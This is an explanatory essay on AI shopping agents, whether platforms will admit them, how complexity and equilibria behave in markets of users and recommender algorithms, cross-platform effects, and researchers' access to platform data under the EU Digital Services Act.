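Sales across a whole market can depend on which agent shoppers use. In the ACES shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored products in the top row instead of the bottom row. If millions of people used the same agent, some sellers could suddenly lose much of their business when one company updated its software.

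The company that runs the agent may also have its own interests. Allouah and colleagues mention that OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025. A company whose agent both recommends products and handles the payment could favour sellers that pay it, just as a feed can favour content that earns more from ads. By Collina and colleagues' reasoning, competition between agents would help users if the agents had different commercial partners, but not if they all favoured whichever seller paid most.

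Users may also find it hard to leave a bad agent. In the worked example with 10 platforms, a user who couldn't take her records to a new agent would have to start again on the 87 items. The faster start with pooled records suggests that a company could spare new users most of that by pooling its users' records. But pooling would favour the largest agent, and people might stay with a mediocre agent for its data, as they do with platforms in the market that Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab describe.

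### Will platforms let agents in?

An agent can compare only the platforms that respond to it. To prevent "walled gardens", Bansal and colleagues designed their market so that any agent can contact any other, and the two Tsinghua and Tencent papers also assume that every platform responds. A platform that earns its money from ads may refuse to respond, because an agent that fetches one video doesn't watch the ads around it.

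Suppose two platforms share 100 visits. A direct visit earns $1, and a visit through an agent earns $0.50. If only one platform admits agents, it attracts 80 of the visits, all through agents. If both do, each gets 50 visits through agents. The earnings, with platform A's first, are:

| | B refuses agents | B admits agents |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses agents | $50 / $50 | $20 / $40 |
| A admits agents | $40 / $20 | $25 / $25 |

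It is an equilibrium for both platforms to refuse agents, since a platform that admitted them while the other refused would fall from $50 to $40. If both admit agents, that is also an equilibrium, because a platform that then shut them out would fall from $25 to $20. Two established platforms would therefore probably keep agents out until something forced a change. A newcomer without direct visitors could start that change, because it has nothing to lose by admitting agents.

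A shop that earns as much from an agent's order as from a person's has more reason to admit agents. If every visit in the example earned $1, a shop that was the only one to admit agents would make $80 instead of $50, so both shops would admit them. Shops that also sell advertising have more to lose, since the agents in the ACES shop were less likely to pick products with a "sponsored" label. Even so, user agents will probably spread sooner in shopping than in entertainment, because shoppers usually know what they need, while many people open a video app without any request that an agent could pass on.

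## How does complexity grow as people and algorithms are added?

A shopper whose agent queries six platforms is linked to six recommender systems. In *The Human-Machine Game*, an essay from around 2021, the blogger kkulkarni describes the internet as a game in which people and algorithms keep changing in response to each other, and claims that its complexity "exponentially increases as the number of links (machine-human interactions) grows". The essay contains no definition of complexity and no argument for the claim, so whether it is true depends on what one counts as complexity.

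### Links, configurations and headcounts

The number of links between users and platforms grows in proportion to the number of users. If 1,000 users can each use 5 platforms, there are at most 5,000 links, and another user adds at most 5. For the same reason, the checking an AI agent has to do grows only in proportion to the number of platforms. The number of possible friendships grows faster, roughly with the square of the number of users, so 1,000 users form 499,500 possible pairs. This is still much slower than exponential growth.

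A configuration records which platform each person is using. If 20 people each choose between 2 platforms, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations, and every additional person doubles the number. If people can use several platforms, each link between a person and a platform can be on or off, so every additional link doubles the number of configurations. In this sense the essay's claim is literally true. With 5,000 links, the number of configurations has 1,506 digits.

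Often, though, only the number of users on each platform matters. If 20 users choose between 2 platforms, the first platform has anywhere from 0 to 20 of them, so there are 21 possible states.

| Users choosing one of 2 platforms | Possible links | Configurations | Headcounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 40 | 80 | About 1.1 trillion | 41 |

A system with a huge number of configurations can still be easy to predict. Twenty coin tosses also have 1,048,576 possible outcomes, yet the number of heads will be between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time. The exponential number of configurations becomes a problem only when it matters which people are on each platform, not just how many.

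### When headcounts are not enough

In the voter model, each step picks two connected people at random, and the first copies the second's opinion. Banisch and Lima (2012) show in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* that the number of people holding each opinion is enough to calculate the odds of what happens next only if every pair of people is equally likely to interact.

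When some viewers aren't friends with each other, knowing how many people use each app may not be enough to work out the odds that someone switches. Suppose two of three viewers use app A and one uses app B. If all three are friends, the B user has a 1/3 chance of switching to A in the next step, whichever viewer she is. If the second and third viewers stop being friends, her chance depends on which viewer she is. It is 1/2 if she is the first viewer, who is still friends with both of the others, and 1/4 if she is the second or third.

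Part of the simplification still applies because the second and third viewers remain interchangeable. An analyst has to track 6 states, compared with 4 headcounts and 8 configurations.

Personalisation has a similar effect. If an app treats two kinds of people differently, the analyst needs a separate headcount for each kind. *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models* (2012) makes the general point that the more people differ, the finer the description has to be. For 20 users in equal groups choosing between 2 platforms, the number of states rises like this:

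| Kinds of user | States to track |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 121 |
| 4 | 1,296 |
| 10 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

Real platforms are probably somewhere in the middle of this table. Recommender systems typically sort users by similarity, as kkulkarni points out, and this would be useless if everyone were unique.

Memory adds states even if people are identical. Suppose that what a viewer does tonight depends on which of two apps she chose on each of the last ten evenings. She then has 1,024 possible histories, and there are roughly 10⁴² ways to distribute 20 such viewers among them. The apps' histories add states too, since a model's current recommendations depend on years of logs, and two apps with the same audience today may have models trained on very different logs.

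According to *From Microscopic Heterogeneity to Macroscopic Complexity in the Contrarian Voter Model* (2015), models of interacting agents usually can't be reduced to self-contained headcounts. Researchers still often use headcounts as an approximation and check the results against simulations. The approximation may be good enough to forecast an app's total audience, but it is less likely to show which group of friends will leave next.

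### Finding an equilibrium

A large number of configurations can also make an equilibrium hard to find. Suppose 20 creators each choose one of 10 topics. A computer can check whether one set of choices is an equilibrium by testing only 180 alternatives, 9 for each creator. But there are 10²⁰ sets of choices, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years.

Clever methods can avoid most of this search in many games, but no known method is fast in every game. Acharya and colleagues mention in passing that the difficulty grows with the number of players and choices. If even a powerful computer can't find a market's equilibrium, there is little reason to expect creators with partial information to reach it.

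Finding an equilibrium may be easier in most markets than in the worst case. Acharya and colleagues tested a simple method on simulated and real data about users' tastes. They went through the creators in random order, let the first one who could gain by switching do so, and started again until nobody could gain. There were few alternatives to test because each creator in their model does best with a single feature. The method almost always reached an equilibrium in relatively few steps, although they have no proof that it must.

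### Players who chase each other

Even if an equilibrium is easy to find, players who learn may never settle there. Suppose a clickbait producer competes with an app's filter. The producer can write titles as questions or as lists, and the filter can block only one style at a time. Each Monday, the filter retrains to block last week's style. Each Thursday, the producer switches styles if its current one is blocked.

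| | Filter blocks | Producer uses |
|---|---|---|
| First Monday | Questions | Questions |
| First Thursday | Questions | Lists |
| Second Monday | Lists | Lists |
| Second Thursday | Lists | Questions |

On the third Monday, the filter blocks questions again and the cycle restarts. The only equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random, with equal probability for each style. Over a month, both sides use each style half the time, so the averages match the equilibrium even though neither side settles. But anyone who knows the cycle can predict next week's style with certainty, which would be impossible if both sides were choosing at random.

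The filter and the producer have opposite goals, so every improvement for one sets back the other, and each learns from data that the other is about to make obsolete. By contrast, the two-platform simulations of retraining mostly ended in stable specialisation because users and systems were both reducing the same errors.

### A market that rolls downhill

Some games can't cycle because every move that benefits a player also lowers a single number, which mathematicians call a potential function. In the opening example of two apps deciding whether to adopt autoplay, the number of feeds without autoplay works as a potential. It falls from two to one to zero as the firms switch, and neither firm benefits from switching back. The contest over clickbait can't have a potential because it returns to its starting point after four moves, and a number that fell with each move would be lower by then.

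Zhu and colleagues found a potential for their model of the market inside one app. In the formula for which clip a user tries, each clip's popularity is raised to the power *r*, which measures how much people follow the crowd. Each creator then chooses the most profitable quality at the current level of attention. With fixed visibility, the potential has four parts:

potential = visibility gap − *r* × quality + *r* × evenness + *r* × production cost

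The visibility gap measures how far people's attention departs from the visibility set by the platform. Quality is the average logarithm of each clip's quality, with more weight on the clips people try most. Because the potential falls over time, attention tends to follow the platform's ranking, quality tends to rise and costs tend to fall, but attention also tends to become less even. These tendencies conflict, so one part may get worse while the total improves.

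Zhu and colleagues prove that the combined reactions of users and creators are equivalent to mirror descent, a standard method for minimising a function, which here is the potential. In each round, mirror descent multiplies every clip's share of attention by a factor that is larger where more attention would lower the potential faster, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The participants don't need to know that the potential exists.

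The potential works like a landscape, with the market as a ball that rolls downhill. If the landscape has one valley, the market ends up there wherever it starts. If creators' costs rise with the square of quality, the paper's condition guarantees a single valley when *r* is below 0.5. To see the difference, take two equally able creators with equal visibility, one of whom starts with 60% of attention. The paper's formula gives that creator these shares:

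| | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| After 1 round | 55.1% | 64.8% |
| After 2 rounds | 52.5% | 71.3% |
| After 3 rounds | 51.3% | 79.7% |

An early lead disappears if popularity has little influence on people's choices, but if it has a lot, the leader eventually gets everything. The potential rules out endless cycles, but the winner still depends on how the market began, since either creator would win with the same head start. Ranking by popularity has the same effect as raising *r*, so a platform that adds 0.2 to an *r* of 0.4 could turn a market that evens out into one where the leader takes everything.

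Zhu and colleagues also simulated 50 creators from 100 random starting points. For each ranking rule, the market's overall quality, costs and inequality were the same from every start. But the simulation they describe in most detail uses an *r* of 0.3 and weak ranking effects, which keeps the landscape to a single valley, so it doesn't test what happens when there are several.

The model is simple because it leaves out most of what made headcounts fail. It has no friendships or personalisation, everyone agrees on a clip's quality, and popularity is the only thing carried over from the past. Total attention is fixed, and there is only one platform, which follows a set ranking rule. For some ranking rules, the model matches mirror descent only approximately. Two platforms that retrain in response to each other might have a potential function, as the autoplay example does, or they might keep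 adjusting to each other without settling, like the filter and the clickbait producer.

A falling potential also doesn't prove that anyone is better off. In the autoplay example, the potential falls at every step and both firms still end up worse off. This limits Zhu and colleagues' comparison of their result to Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which self-interest leads a market to good outcomes.

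### Effects that cross platforms

One of kkulkarni's examples is Fleetwood Mac's song "Dreams", which returned to the charts decades after its release because a TikTok user filmed himself skateboarding to it. A streaming service would log a sudden rise in plays of the song. Its recommender system would then suggest the song to more listeners, and its engineers might credit their own system with a revival that started on TikTok.

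Habits also move between apps. A viewer who gets used to fast cuts on TikTok may start skipping slow videos on YouTube. YouTube's system learns that she dislikes slow videos, but it can't determine whether she was always impatient or became impatient on another app.

Experiments inside each company don't fully solve this problem. Suppose that apps A and B both change their algorithms, and a viewer's late-night viewing depends on both changes (the numbers are invented):

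| | B keeps the old algorithm | B uses the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old algorithm | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| A uses the new algorithm | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |

If A runs a test after B's change, it finds that its new algorithm adds 8 minutes. B finds the same if it tests after A's change. The two effects add up to 16 minutes, although viewing rose by only 10. If each had tested before the other changed, each would have found 2 minutes. All these tests are accurate, but 6 of the 10 extra minutes appear only when both algorithms have changed, so there is no single correct way to divide them between the apps. If platforms' effects can all depend on one another, researchers need to measure every combination of old and new algorithms. That would take 32 groups of users for 5 platforms, and the number grows exponentially, doubling with each platform added.

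In practice, even one clean comparison is hard to get. *Social Physics* (2026) describes recommender systems, navigation apps and chatbots as interventions that adapt to people, "often without an untreated control group". Some effects also appear only when many people use a system. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) cites a traffic simulation in which navigation apps increased travel times and emissions once enough drivers used them, an effect that a trial with a few hundred drivers would have missed.

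Pedreschi and colleagues also explain why ordinary platform data can't show how people and algorithms change each other. The data typically record what users chose, but not what the system had recommended or how often it retrained. Researchers would need to follow the recommendations, people's reactions and the retraining through repeated cycles of the loop. Only the companies have that information, each for its own service.

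### What researchers can get from platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission has designated 28 of them, including ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which it added on 31 August 2026. These three have until January 2027 to comply with the rules for very large services.

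The law has separate procedures for public and non-public data. Researchers apply directly to the platform for data that anyone can see on it, such as posts and likes. For non-public data, they have had to apply to a national regulator since 29 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) gives examples of what they can request:

- what individual users saw and how they engaged with it
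- who is connected to whom
- the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations
- the results of tests of new features

This covers much of what Pedreschi and colleagues ask for. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) add that platforms should supply documentation such as changelogs, which might help researchers work out when an algorithm changed. Applicants must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. The regulator should decide on an application or explain a delay within 80 working days. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. A study of whether rival feeds together keep teenagers awake seems to qualify, but one of how TikTok takes viewers from YouTube might not.

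In practice, researchers have got very little non-public data so far. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, reports from a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller that regulators had not approved any applications for such data. Matheson, in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, mentions a report that Ireland's regulator, which handles most of the large platforms, had rejected one application.

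Even public data has been hard to get. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's promise to give free access through its data interface and make faster decisions. But Samuel (2026) warns in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that researchers will have to test whether X keeps the promise.

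Platforms also produce the data that researchers use to study them. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* reports that the Commission's Victor Alamercery acknowledged at a November event that researchers will need to check such data against other sources, including court documents. The FTC's case against Meta is one source of such documents.

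The rules are least helpful for studying effects that cross platforms. Bruns notes that researchers must apply separately for each platform. A researcher following the same viewers from TikTok to YouTube would need two approvals, and would still have to match accounts across two datasets that are likely to hide people's identities. It may be easier to recruit volunteers who share their own histories from both apps and let researchers log their phone use, as participants in the Facebook and Instagram payment experiments did. Researchers could then pay a random half of them to avoid one app and see whether the recommendations on their other apps change.
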